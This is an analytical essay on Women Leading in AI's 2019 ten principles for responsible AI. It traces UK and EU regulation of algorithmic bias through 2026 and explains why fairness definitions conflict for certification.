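# Women Leading in AI's 2019 report: ten principles for responsible AI

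## The network, the report and its case for regulation

Women Leading in AI is a network of women from technology, science, politics, business and think tanks. It began in Britain in 2018, and in 2019 it published *10 Principles of Responsible AI*, a list of demands aimed mainly at the UK government. The word "principles" is a little misleading, because the network wanted laws, public bodies and money. Technology companies were also publishing principles in large numbers at the time, but most of those described how a company hoped to behave.

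### How the network began

The network's best-known founders are Ivana Bartoletti, a privacy specialist, and Allison Gardner, a computer scientist at Keele University. In March 2018 Bartoletti wrote an article for the Guardian about women and AI. She chaired the Fabian Women's Network, part of the Fabian Society, a left-of-centre group with ties to the Labour Party. The Fabian women ran a series on the subject, and a conference at the London School of Economics followed. Gardner organised the conference and Bartoletti chaired it, according to an attendee's account, Digital Jersey's *Meet the female leaders and influencers of Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

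Several themes of the 2019 list came up that day. Catherine Colebrook of the think tank IPPR cited research that women are less likely to look for different jobs, and so less likely to retrain when automation removes their current ones. Participants asked whether someone should check algorithms for bias, and whether the law should require AI to reflect the diversity of its users. The write-up also includes a remark that Enron, the US energy company that overstated its earnings by hundreds of millions of dollars, had a fabulous code of ethics and ignored it. The network later showed similar impatience with voluntary codes.

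Best Practice AI's *Women Leading in AI puts forth 10 principles for responsible AI* gives the fullest account of the report's launch. Best Practice AI, a London firm that advises organisations on adopting AI, credits the report to the network as a body and dates it to 2019. RegHorizon's biographical page *Ivana Bartoletti* refers to a "2018 report", probably through confusion with the network's launch, which the page dates to May 2018.

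Both founders have continued to work on AI. Gardner is now the Labour MP for Stoke-on-Trent South. In the Commons debate *Creative Industries* (2025), she spoke as a member of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee and co-chair of the all-party group on AI. Bartoletti runs privacy and AI governance at the IT company Wipro, according to AI Magazine's *Top100 Women 2026* (2026).

### The ten recommendations

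The network's proposals added to existing regulation. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was the UK's data protection regulator. It took complaints about the misuse of personal data and could fine offenders. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a newer government body, advised ministers on data and AI but had no enforcement powers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that had applied in the UK since May 2018, set the rules for handling personal data, including some limits on decisions made solely by machines. In Great Britain the Equality Act 2010 banned discrimination on grounds such as sex, race and disability. It also banned indirect discrimination, where an organisation applies a rule to everyone that puts one group at a particular disadvantage and cannot justify doing so.

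Best Practice AI gives the ten recommendations in this order:

1. Regulate the deployment of AI on the model of medicines.
2. Establish an AI regulatory function alongside the ICO and CDEI, to audit algorithms, investigate individuals' complaints and issue fines for breaches of the GDPR and of equality and human rights law.
3. Introduce a Certificate of Fairness for AI systems, with a "kite mark", a visible label, to display it.
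4. Make algorithm impact assessments mandatory for organisations whose AI systems significantly affect individuals.
5. Require public bodies that use AI for particular purposes to tell citizens that a machine made the decision, how it reached it, and what would have to change for a different outcome.
6. Reduce the liability of companies that hold the certificate.
7. Compel companies and other organisations to publish the effect of AI on their workforce and to offer retraining to employees whose jobs they automate.
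8. Where redeployment is impossible, compel companies to pay into a digital skills fund for those employees.
9. Carry out an audit of the skills that the spread of AI will require.
10. Set up education and training to meet those needs, with content on data ethics and a programme to bring young women and other underrepresented groups into technology.

The second item shows most clearly what the network thought was missing from the law in 2019. A hiring algorithm that marked women down could already breach the Equality Act. But somebody had to bring the case, and a rejected applicant would seldom know that an algorithm was involved, let alone how it had treated other applicants. On this point the network was asking more for an official to inspect algorithms than for a new prohibition.

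### Demands among voluntary principles

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, began collecting AI ethics guidelines from around the world in 2019. Its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) sorts them by whether the issuer can enforce them. A "binding agreement" comes from a body that can punish breaches. A "voluntary commitment" is a promise with no stated consequence for breaking it. A "recommendation", such as an NGO's catalogue of demands, is addressed to others or calls for measures that the issuer cannot carry out itself. The inventory lists the network's report as a "recommendation". This label reflects the network's position as a pressure group without powers and does not indicate how soft its proposals were. Of the 173 guidelines in the final collection, only a few had any oversight or enforcement mechanism.

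*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in a larger count. It classified 200 documents, many of them taken from the AlgorithmWatch inventory, so the two sources are not independent. Of these documents, 56% only made recommendations, 24% set out self-regulation or voluntary commitments, and 20% proposed state regulation. About 98% contained guidance without legal force, and 4.5% contained binding rules (a document could contain both).

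The network was probably not part of that 4.5%, because every document that Corrêa and colleagues counted as binding seems to have come from a government. Governments produced 24% of the sample, or 48 documents, and 18.7% of those, or nine, proposed binding rules. Nine is also 4.5% of the full sample of 200. Corrêa and colleagues themselves remark that only governments can make such rules. Their figures show how little binding law governments were proposing, but do not measure how many campaigners were demanding it.

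In *Discriminating Systems*, the US research institute AI Now also called for compulsory testing, independent audits and public tracking of where AI is used, and went further by asking whether certain systems should exist at all. The A+ Alliance, which campaigns for gender equality in automated decision-making, preferred a milder measure, an impact assessment that organisations carry out on themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 84 guidelines, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found that mainly data protection offices and non-profits proposed audits as a route to transparency, while companies mostly suggested technical fixes. They list "A Certificate of Fairness" among the measures for building trust. They cite its source again under solidarity, the rarest of their eleven themes, which appeared in only 6 of the 84 guidelines and mostly in connection with jobs. On that evidence,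 the network's interest in displaced workers was more unusual than its interest in bias.

### The argument, premise by premise

The reasoning behind the ten recommendations is spread across public statements by the founders and their allies. They argued, roughly, that algorithms carry human values and past discrimination, that the people who build them do not resemble the people they affect, and that the results harm women and minorities. They added that companies had not fixed these problems themselves, and concluded that elected governments must therefore set binding rules.

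Of these steps, the one about inherited discrimination is the best supported. At the launch Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, said that "data is computation done in advance". A system trained on ten years of hiring decisions learns to imitate them, including any prejudice in them. An opinion on gender equality from the European Commission (2020) says that bias can enter through the training data and through biased people who write biased algorithms. A research paper quoted by IMD, a Swiss business school, adds that bias can also come from how an organisation uses a system.

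The premise about builders is accurate. Women make up barely a fifth of the UK's technology workforce, according to BCS (2025), the British professional body for computing. Hinchliffe (2025) reports that men also dominate among the founders and investors of private AI companies, who hold most of the board seats. It is less clear how the premise supports the argument. If a team with equal numbers of men and women trains a system on ten years of hiring records that favour men, the system will favour men too, unless someone on the team thinks to check. Whether mixed teams check more often is an empirical question that these figures do not answer.

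Measurements of harm are better evidence than the anecdotes that filled the press coverage. Naze (2020), in *How might companies mitigate gender bias in ML?*, summarises *Gender Shades*, a study which found that software for classifying faces by gender worked worse for women, and worst for women of colour. Corrêa and colleagues cite a 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a risk-scoring program in the US justice system. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have been labelled high-risk. Both findings concern particular systems, and the COMPAS disparity was by race, so neither supports Gardner's broader statement in Keele University's *Keele academic discusses women and AI at Chatham House* that women "are most likely to be negatively affected" by badly made AI.

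The robotics researcher Alan Winfield saw little sign that companies had corrected themselves. In *My top three policy and governance issues in AI/ML*, Winfield (2019) counted at least 22 sets of ethical principles since January 2017, several of them from large technology companies, and found evidence of their effect inside those companies hard to find. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) describes such principles as often vague, open to many readings and difficult to turn into daily work. Some critics went further and suspected that companies liked principles because they kept regulation away, a suspicion that Jobin and colleagues also record. The lack of evidence does not prove that nothing changed, since a company might improve its systems without publishing anything. However, the companies were asking for trust and held the records that could have justified it.

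The last step of the argument has a gap, because the failure of companies does not show that government will do better. In 2020 the UK government awarded school grades by algorithm, then backed down after a public outcry. Gardner pointed out in *Don't write off algorithms* that the government had got many things wrong even though it had published its own guidelines for trustworthy AI and paid for several expert advisory bodies. Gardner thought new laws could help, but that legislation moves slowly, attracts lobbying and falls behind the technology, so the article also argued for quicker "nudges", such as a public label on any government service that uses AI. This does not refute the case for binding rules, since the fifth recommendation would bind public bodies specifically. But the network's argument needs a premise it rarely stated, that a regulator can act with some independence from the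 ministers whose departments it inspects.

### Framing and examples

The group put its case more sharply to the press than in its list of recommendations. 7wData's *Women Leading In AI (WLinAI) Demand Tough Controls On Discriminatory Algorithms* (2019), a repost of a press article, reports that the group demanded that the UK government "takes back control of technology". Intentionally or not, the phrase echoed the Leave campaign's slogan in the 2016 referendum on EU membership. Bartoletti told the press that politics should "get a grip" and set rules so that AI does not act "as a puppet for men's assumptions and desires". Nothing in the ten recommendations resembles this language. They refer to individuals, citizens and employees, and only the tenth singles out young women.

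Bartoletti saw value in the technology. The same statement refers to its "enormous benefits", and she described algorithms as useful tools that free people for work needing creativity and discretion. Her complaint was about who decides what the tools are for. On this view, AI is primarily a question of power and governance rather than engineering, which explains why a network with many technologists wrote so little about technical methods for removing bias.

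The examples in the coverage vary in quality. In one, critics accused a search engine of ethnic bias in its image results for "unprofessional hairstyles". This is good evidence that old prejudices resurface in new systems, but poor evidence about engineers, because an image search matches pictures partly by the words around them and can reproduce a prejudice that no engineer at the company shares. The example also doesn't show how often such results occur, or whether anyone lost a job or a service because of them.

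Female voice assistants show almost the reverse. People chose to give them a woman's voice and an obliging manner. No data forced them to, and a different group of people might have chosen otherwise. Companies often defend the choice by citing research in which consumers prefer a female voice. In response, an article from the World Economic Forum (2019) questions how much of that preference comes from stereotypes about who does an assistant's job. This is a fair point, but it moves the source of the problem from the designers to the customers. It is also hard to see which of the ten recommendations would cover an assistant's voice, since the voice is not used to make decisions about anyone. An impact assessment, for instance, would apply only to systems with a significant effect on individuals.

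The example closest to the network's proposals got the least attention. Critics had accused a social media platform of showing certain job advertisements only to men. The harm is plausible, since women cannot apply for a job they never see, and an existing law might forbid the practice. The accusation alone does not establish the cause. An employer may have asked for a male audience, which would be old-fashioned discrimination with a new tool, or the platform's software may have learned that men click more. The second cause might come to light only if someone examined the software's results, as the network wanted a regulator to do.

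Bartoletti still argues by example. In The Current's *Women leaders at PepsiCo., the NFL and Spotify speak out* (2024), she describes a dialogue that ChatGPT wrote between two children, in which the boy plans to study engineering and the girl chooses art. One dialogue shows that the system can produce the stereotype, but showing a systematic bias would require requesting the dialogue many times with varied wording and counting how often the stereotype appears.

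### The launch in Parliament

The network launched the report to a full room at the Houses of Parliament. Jo Stevens, a Labour MP on the Commons committee for digital, culture, media and sport, told the audience that big technology companies had run out of time to regulate themselves, given their recent failures to behave ethically. Roger Taylor of the CDEI said that the power to decide what counts as fair is unequally distributed, and that the people most affected by a decision often do not hold it. The network's third recommendation raises the same problem, because it would leave the criteria for a Certificate of Fairness to be set at industry level, where the people affected are usually not represented.

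Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who had chaired the House of Lords committee on AI, responded to the objection that the network's proposals would hold British companies back. He argued that regulation can create commercial opportunities, and that leaving inventions unregulated for fear of losing a competitive edge is unsustainable. He has continued to argue for regulation. In Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future*, a parliamentary group with Clement-Jones as vice-chair calls for rebalancing power and accountability between government, Parliament and regulation.

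Regulation almost certainly need not hinder innovation, because a single helpful rule is enough to make that true. For example, a council that cannot tell a fair screening tool from an unfair one may sensibly buy neither, and a standard it trusts would let the better product sell. A minister would need the stronger claim that these ten measures together would do more good than harm to the companies under them, and Best Practice AI's account of the evening contains no evidence for that.

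The network seems to have expected compliance to cost companies something. Its sixth recommendation offers certified companies reduced liability in order "to foster innovation and competitiveness", an inducement that makes little sense if compliance pays for itself. The burden would also be heavier for small companies. An impact assessment takes up a much larger share of a ten-person company's time than of Google's, and approval before sale delays income that a start-up may need to survive. In a 2019 study that AlgorithmWatch summarises, some developers saw ethical principles as an obstacle to innovation, some treated them as one more compliance task, and some thought ethics gave their products an advantage in the market.

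Clement-Jones's argument works best for the last of these groups, and only if buyers can tell whose products have earned the advantage. Jobin and colleagues found guidelines that treat public trust as necessary for AI to fulfil its potential, and a smaller number of sources that warned that trust may weaken scrutiny. A rule that reassured customers without a sound test behind it would help sales without reducing bias.

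## Medicines-style approval, impact assessments and an AI regulator

A company normally cannot sell a new medicine in Britain until a regulator has judged the evidence for it. The network wanted something similar for AI, and three of its ten recommendations together form a set of checks. A system would need approval before going into use (recommendation 1). The organisation using the system, such as a bank or a council, would be responsible for an algorithm impact assessment (recommendation 4). An AI regulatory function (recommendation 2) would audit systems already running and punish breaches.

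### From drug trials to AI trials

A new drug goes through laboratory tests and then trials in people. Phase I trials look for safety problems, usually in a small group. Phase II trials test whether the drug works, and phase III trials compare it with the standard treatment. The company sends the results to the regulator, in the UK the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which grants or refuses a licence for stated uses. Monitoring continues in phase IV, after the drug goes on sale, because some harms are too rare or too slow to appear in a trial. For example, the maker of Vioxx, an anti-inflammatory drug, withdrew it from the market in 2004 over a link to heart attacks and strokes.

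In Best Practice AI's account, recommendation 1 is a single sentence that doesn't explain how these stages would apply to software. Belenguer (2022) worked out one version in *AI bias*. In phase I, developers test the system in a closed virtual environment, check the quality of its data and run software such as FairTest, which searches for links between a system's outputs and attributes like race or gender. In phase II, the system interacts with people through a limited number of devices while trained testers look for bias. Phase III is a bias impact assessment, which takes into account everyone with a stake in the system and checks it against four values: human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Phase IV is general release, with monitoring, a simple way for users to report bias, and compensation for people the system harms.

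Belenguer also borrows the practice of comparing results between groups. A man and a woman with the same salary and credit record should get the same mortgage rate, and if the woman's is higher, the lender needs a good reason. This test is easy to run, but it would miss some discrimination, because a woman whose employer underpays her would report a lower salary.

Belenguer's four phases match drug trials less closely than they appear to. A drug has to work, and phase III compares it with the existing treatment. Belenguer's phases look for bias and other harms, so nobody has to show that a hiring tool picks good employees, or that it treats women better than the recruiters it replaces. The comparison with recruiters matters a good deal for the network's purposes, because a tool with some bias may still be an improvement on biased recruiters, and a regulator that refused it would leave the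 worse option in place. Belenguer calls the model simplified and focused on bias, so a fuller version could add the missing tests.

### Does the analogy hold?

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, defended the comparison between AI and medicines at a hearing of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, transcribed in *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). She said that pharmaceuticals and AI were both big business, able to do enormous good and a lot of damage, and that no developed country would dream of doing without a medicines regulator. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, replied that people had also compared AI to fire and electricity, but he did not say which comparison was right. Governments usually leave general-purpose technologies like these to the regulators of each sector.

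Chakrabarti's reasons support having a regulator of some kind, but they would apply equally well to cars or banks. The case for approval before sale depends more on the product itself. A drug is a fixed compound, so a trial from 2020 still applies to the tablet sold in 2026, whereas a software company may update its product every week. A drug also has stated uses, but a customer can use a general language model to sort CVs without telling the developer. And drug trials can count deaths or measure blood pressure, while people disagree about how to measure fairness. For example, a hiring tool often cannot both shortlist men and women in equal proportions and make equally few mistakes about each.

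One reply is that regulators already regulate software. In Great Britain, software that diagnoses disease can count as a medical device, in which case the MHRA regulates it. The manufacturer must state the product's intended purpose, hold evidence of its safety and performance, and monitor it after sale. Higher-risk devices also need a certificate from an independent body, and a significant change can trigger a new assessment.

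This mostly answers the objection about updates but does less to answer the one about uses, because the device rules tie each product to a stated medical purpose. Similar rules would suit a tool sold for screening job applicants but would fit a general-purpose model poorly, unless the licence covered each use separately. The device rules are also lighter than those for medicines, since makers of the lowest-risk products can declare compliance themselves. The precedent therefore supports a more modest system than the network's wording suggests.

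Recommendation 1 also leaves open which systems would need approval. A spam filter and a program that stops benefit payments are both AI, but few people would want to require a licence for the spam filter. The recommendation does not specify who would bear the burden of proof either. A drug company has to show that its product's benefits outweigh the risks. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer without good evidence that its system was fair could not sell it, but it could if the regulator had to prove the system unfair. New products seldom come with much evidence, so this choice would probably matter more than the number of trial phases.

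### Impact assessments

An algorithm impact assessment is a documented review of whom a system could affect, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. Belenguer carries out a simple one on a recruitment tool that Amazon began using in 2014 to pick the best five CVs out of a hundred, although the company said it never used the tool. The software had learned from ten years of selections in a mostly male industry, and it marked down CVs containing the word "woman". Belenguer considers what each group stood to gain or lose. For example, managers wanted the best recruits, and personnel staff could read five CVs more quickly than a hundred, which helps to explain why staff might trust a bad shortlist. An assessment could miss the fault unless it included a test of the software's output.

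Canada has had a compulsory version since 2019. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire before they use software to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people. Some questions add points for risk, such as how long the effects of a decision last and how easily someone can reverse it. Others add points for precautions, such as consulting outside experts or testing the data for bias. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, sets one of four impact levels:

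| Level | Score | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, easily reversed |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably short-term |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible |

Suppose a department wants software to decide claims for a disability benefit, and the department's answers produce a risk score of 58%. This puts the system at level III, where a human must make the final decision. But if the department earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions, it may take 15% off its risk score, which lowers it to 49.3% (58 × 0.85). The system then drops to level II, where the software may refuse a claim without a human taking part.

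The discount rewards departments for taking care, which seems sensible, but it has an odd effect near a boundary, where good paperwork can remove the protection a claimant would probably value most. Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, though they must publish the result and, at level II and above, get a review from outside experts or other qualified people. The directive binds only federal bodies, whereas the network's recommendation covered any organisation whose AI has "a significant effect on individuals".

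That phrase would clearly cover a system that refuses loans or rejects job applicants. It is harder to apply to software that only flags people for someone else to check. At the Joint Committee's hearing, Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), said the tax authority had used AI to find parents claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, the parents had not left permanently. Some had flown out and come home over the Irish land border. An official could say that the software only flagged cases for checking, but a family whose payments stopped would certainly call the effect significant.

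Job advertisements are a harder case because a woman loses little by missing one, but a platform that hides thousands of them from women could change who gets hired across a whole industry. A test of harm to each individual would probably miss this effect. The network would have done better to include effects on groups, particularly as discrimination was its main concern.

### What an AI regulator would add

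Besides handling audits, complaints and fines, the AI regulatory function proposed in recommendation 2 would issue notices and guidance, and ensure that users get a full explanation of algorithms and that the public can scrutinise them. In 2019 the ICO and the EHRC, which enforces the Equality Act, already had many of these powers.

| Proposed power | ICO | EHRC |
|---|---|---|
| Audit algorithms | Yes, where they use personal data | Can demand evidence in a formal inquiry or investigation |
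| Investigate complaints | Yes, about personal data | No general complaints service; supports selected legal cases |
| Issue notices | Yes | Yes, for unlawful acts |
| Issue fines | Yes | No |
| Give guidance | Yes | Yes |

Fines for discrimination would be the largest addition. A woman unlawfully rejected for a job by an algorithm could win compensation at a tribunal, but the EHRC could not fine the employer. Fines under human rights law would add less. As Stephenson explained to the committee, the Human Rights Act applies to public bodies, not private companies, so most such fines would move money from one public budget to another.

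Neither regulator can approve or refuse a new AI product in advance. William Malcolm of the ICO said organisations must consult the office about some high-risk uses of personal data, but it has "no veto as such". Recommendation 1 would therefore need a new legal power, whichever body held it.

A regulator's budget may matter as much as its powers. Stephenson told the committee that the EHRC's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she said amounted to a 35% cut over ten years. She gave the example of an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software, which was worse at recognising black faces, failed to recognise him. He could afford to go to court only because the EHRC supported him. An official investigating complaints for free would have helped him a great deal, but a new regulator as short of money as the EHRC would have to turn most people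 like him away.

### A new body or the existing ones?

Sue Daley of techUK, the technology industry's trade association, raised the main objection at the launch. She urged the audience to consider whether a regulatory body could grow out of an existing institution, to avoid needless complexity and duplicated work. She questioned where to put the function without opposing regulation itself. The network's wording allows for her suggestion, since a function "working alongside" the ICO and CDEI could be a joint team.

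The ICO had already started on part of the work. In March 2019, McDougall's *A call for participation* invited comments on a framework for auditing the use of personal data in machine learning. In the draft that followed, *Guidance on the AI auditing framework*, the ICO lists AI among its top three priorities and promises "a solid methodology to audit AI applications". Most hiring and lending software uses personal data, so a second team of auditors might well have examined the same systems as the ICO's. This supports Daley's point, at least for data protection.

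The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards, took a middle position in 2020. Its report, *UK AI and Public Standards*, calls the framework for AI in the public sector "a work in progress" with notable deficiencies, above all on transparency and data bias. The committee still advised against a dedicated AI regulator. It wanted existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields, and a separate body to look for gaps between them and advise. It thought the CDEI should do this, with a basis in law to make it independent.

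The government never gave the CDEI that legal basis. In 2024 it renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit and kept it inside the science and technology department. The network's demands on public bodies required somebody who could criticise government departments, and an adviser inside one department is badly placed to criticise the others.

The ICO instead gained powers under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 to compel witnesses and to require a technical report on a system from an outside expert, at the company's expense. Malcolm told the Joint Committee that such reports would let the ICO "look under the hood" of AI models. Algorithm audits have come closer to happening than anything else in recommendation 2. The Act also provides for a new Information Commission to take over the ICO's work.

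Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, tried to fill the remaining gap in 2023 with a private member's bill to create an AI Authority. The Authority would have coordinated the regulators, looked for gaps in their coverage and accredited independent auditors. It was more like the body the Committee on Standards in Public Life wanted than the network's, which would have issued fines itself. The Lords passed the bill in 2024, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election. Holmes introduced it again in 2025, but that version did not become law either. In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, Holmes (2026) still argues for a law across all sectors and rejects the current approach as "wait and see".

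### UK policy up to December 2026

Conservative ministers chose in 2023 to rely on existing regulators and principles without legal force. Labour won the 2024 election promising binding rules only for companies developing the most powerful models. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told the Joint Committee in October 2025 that the promised consultation had reportedly slipped to 2026, and that they expected a bill too narrow to cover even systems like ChatGPT. In June 2026, a member of the House of Lords was still asking when the consultation would begin, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

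The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its conclusions that September, after ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), finds that many regulators deal with some of the harms but none coordinates the others, and calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator. A summary on Parliament's website, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that some uses should be illegal, other high-risk systems should need prior approval, and low-risk systems should face lighter duties.

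These proposals closely resemble the network's, and they improve on recommendation 1 by limiting approval to high-risk systems. The committee also wanted to move responsibility up the supply chain. Current law places it mainly on the organisation using a system, which may know far less about the system than the developer does.

The regulators were less enthusiastic about a single body. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI. Breeze said Ofcom would want any coordinating body to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise, and Stephenson wanted the government to fund existing regulators first. Existing regulators know the work best, but they also have an obvious interest in keeping it.

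The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The campaign group Privacy International complains in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline for a reply passed with no commitments, but it probably wrote this before the reply appeared. Ten days after the reply, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that international principles should come before a British AI law. He hoped for a G20 agreement in November 2027 and gave no timetable for a bill.

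By this time ministers were talking mostly about the most advanced models. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement by the minister for AI, describes how the government's AI Security Institute tests such models before release and sets out plans for dealing with cyber attacks and runaway AI agents. It does not mention bias. The institute depends on companies' cooperation. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a report by MPs, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a system's deployment.

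In a BBC interview on 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a legal duty to test advanced models before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that Reynolds feared Britain could lose access to the models under such a law. The risk is real for a country that buys its best AI from American companies, but it has little bearing on most of what the network asked for. Requiring a council to assess its benefits software, or an employer to open its hiring tool to an auditor, would not drive an American developer out of Britain. Approval would be more of a problem if the duty fell on the developer of a general model than if it fell on whoever turned the model into a hiring tool.

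### The European Union's version

The EU has gone further with its AI Act, in force since August 2024, which lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Before selling a system for one of these uses, the provider must manage its risks, check its training data for bias, document how it works and allow for human oversight. After sale, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents. A substantially modified system must be assessed again. Public bodies and some private companies, such as banks that score borrowers, must also assess a system's effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use it.

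This covers much of recommendations 1 and 4, but unlike with medicines, no regulator examines the evidence beforehand for most of the listed uses, including hiring. The provider carries out the assessment itself and declares that the system complies. National authorities can investigate later and impose fines, so enforcement depends heavily on how many inspectors they employ.

Companies do not yet have to meet these duties. The rules for uses such as hiring were due to apply in August 2026. In July, as the National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A British company that sells a hiring tool in Germany will have to comply from December 2027, even if Parliament has passed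 nothing similar by then.

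## Fairness certificates and explanations of public decisions

Licences and audits mostly involve companies and officials, but two of the network's other proposals would have given information directly to the public. Recommendation 3 was a Certificate of Fairness for AI systems, displayed as a kite mark. Recommendation 5 would have required public bodies to explain automated decisions to citizens.

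Under recommendation 6, companies that held a fairness certificate would face reduced liability. A bank, for example, might submit its loan software for testing, show the mark on its website, and have some protection if a rejected applicant sued. This arrangement benefits the public only if the test detects unfair software, and whoever writes the test must first decide what "fair" means.

### Defining "fair"

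Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In group A, 500 of them would repay it, and in group B, 250 would. In each group, the bank's software approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, so it makes mistakes at the same rate in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, and approved | 400 of 500 | 200 of 250 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 100 of 500 | 150 of 750 |
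| All approved | 500 (50%) | 350 (35%) |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 57% |

A certifier who compared error rates would pass this software, but one who compared approval rates would fail it because group A gets far more loans. A third might object that an approval is much less reliable in group B, where 43% of borrowers don't repay their loans.

The bank cannot adjust its way out of the problem. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that links these quantities for any yes-or-no prediction. Applied to loans, it reads:

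false approvals = p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r × (1 − m)

"False approvals" is the share of bad payers the bank approves, p is the share of the group who would repay, r is the share of approved applicants who repay, and m is the share of good payers the bank refuses. If r and m are the same in both groups but p differs, false approvals must differ too. For example, the bank could raise r to 80% in group B and still refuse only 20% of the group's good payers, but only by approving just 50 of its 750 bad payers. A bad payer in group A would then be three times as likely to get a loan as one in group B.

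Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They required that a score of 70% mean a 70% chance of repayment in each group, that good payers get the same average score in every group, and that bad payers do too. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups repay at the same rate. The proof also applies to human loan officers, so replacing the software with people would not remove the conflict.

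This conflict explains much of the argument over COMPAS, the American risk-scoring program. Its critics compared error rates and found a large racial gap. Its developer answered that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for black and white defendants. Both were right about the numbers. In the data Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a label that was equally reliable for both groups had to produce unequal error rates. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and a court can't use the equation to decide which measure it should care about.

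The conflict is less severe if the certifier accepts small differences. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Possibility of Fairness* that people who use these systems seldom need exact equality, and a gap of 2%, 5% or even 10% may be acceptable. On five real datasets, they found many models that came close to satisfying several fairness criteria at once.

Better software could bring the imaginary bank within such a margin. Suppose it still approved 80% of good payers in each group, but only 45 bad payers in group A and 33 in group B. It would approve 9% of group A's bad payers and 4.4% of group B's, while 90% and 86% of approved applicants would repay. These gaps are all under five points. But the bank would approve 44.5% of group A and only 23.3% of group B, a wider gap than before. It would qualify for a certificate based on error rates and reliability despite giving group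 A nearly twice as many loans as group B.

Adding more tests would not completely settle the matter. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) proved that software can pass any finite list of fairness criteria and still fail another, as long as the two groups' data differ at all. A certificate relies on such a list. The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because the remaining failure could be any measurable difference between the groups, including one that nobody would call unjust. Smola and Smola also show that well-chosen criteria shrink the largest difference that could remain. A certifier could reasonably claim that a system had passed certain tests, but labelling it simply "fair" would be an overstatement.

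Companies can also design a system to pass a fairness test without making it fair. Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024), in *Fair by design*, give the example of hiring software that discriminates against women, which its developers fix by adding a rule to select one woman for every man. The software then selects equal numbers of women and men, but it may still be bad at judging which women to select. Kaas and colleagues propose that developers write an "assurance case", a structured argument with evidence that covers the system from design to use. Outsiders could challenge this argument more easily than a score, but reading it would take time and expertise that the people a kite mark is meant for don't have.

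### Food labels and industry criteria

According to Best Practice AI, the criteria would be "defined at industry level, similarly to food labelling regulations". Food labels are an odd model for industry control, because in Britain the law sets most of what a label must include, such as ingredients and allergens, and local councils enforce it. "Industry level" may only mean that lenders and recruiters need different criteria, which is sensible but does not settle who would write them.

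A fairness mark also differs from a food label because it gives everyone the same verdict. A food label mostly lists contents, so a person with a nut allergy and a person counting calories can each look for what matters to them. The network could have followed the comparison more closely by asking companies to publish approval and error rates for each group and letting readers judge.

Shoppers can also decide not to buy a product, whereas a job applicant doesn't choose the software that reads her CV. The main audience for the mark would be employers and banks, who want a fair tool partly to avoid lawsuits but do not suffer when it rejects someone unfairly. The statistician Cathy O'Neil's clients were also companies that relied on algorithms, such as the rental start-up Rentlogic, when she launched an audit seal. Wired's *This logo is like an “organic” sticker for algorithms* compared that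 seal to a food sticker.

As the loan example shows, if industry wrote the criteria, a trade association could choose whichever definition of fairness its members already met and still publish only true figures. Industry still has to be involved, because lenders know how their software works and which data they hold. Brookings (2022), a US think tank, discussed a rating modelled on Energy Star, the American label for efficient appliances, with consumer groups and government agencies helping to set it up. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2024) wanted an independent non-profit to run AI certification, with half its representation from the Global South. Either arrangement would partly address Roger Taylor's point at the launch about who gets to decide what is fair.

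### Trials of certification in Britain

For *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), the CDEI interviewed experts on certification in fields such as aerospace and medical devices. It reported that certification was consistently one of the last parts of a regulatory system to mature, because a certifier needs an agreed standard to test against. Several international AI standards were still in draft at the time. The centre saw a possible future for voluntary certificates of fairness alongside compulsory safety rules.

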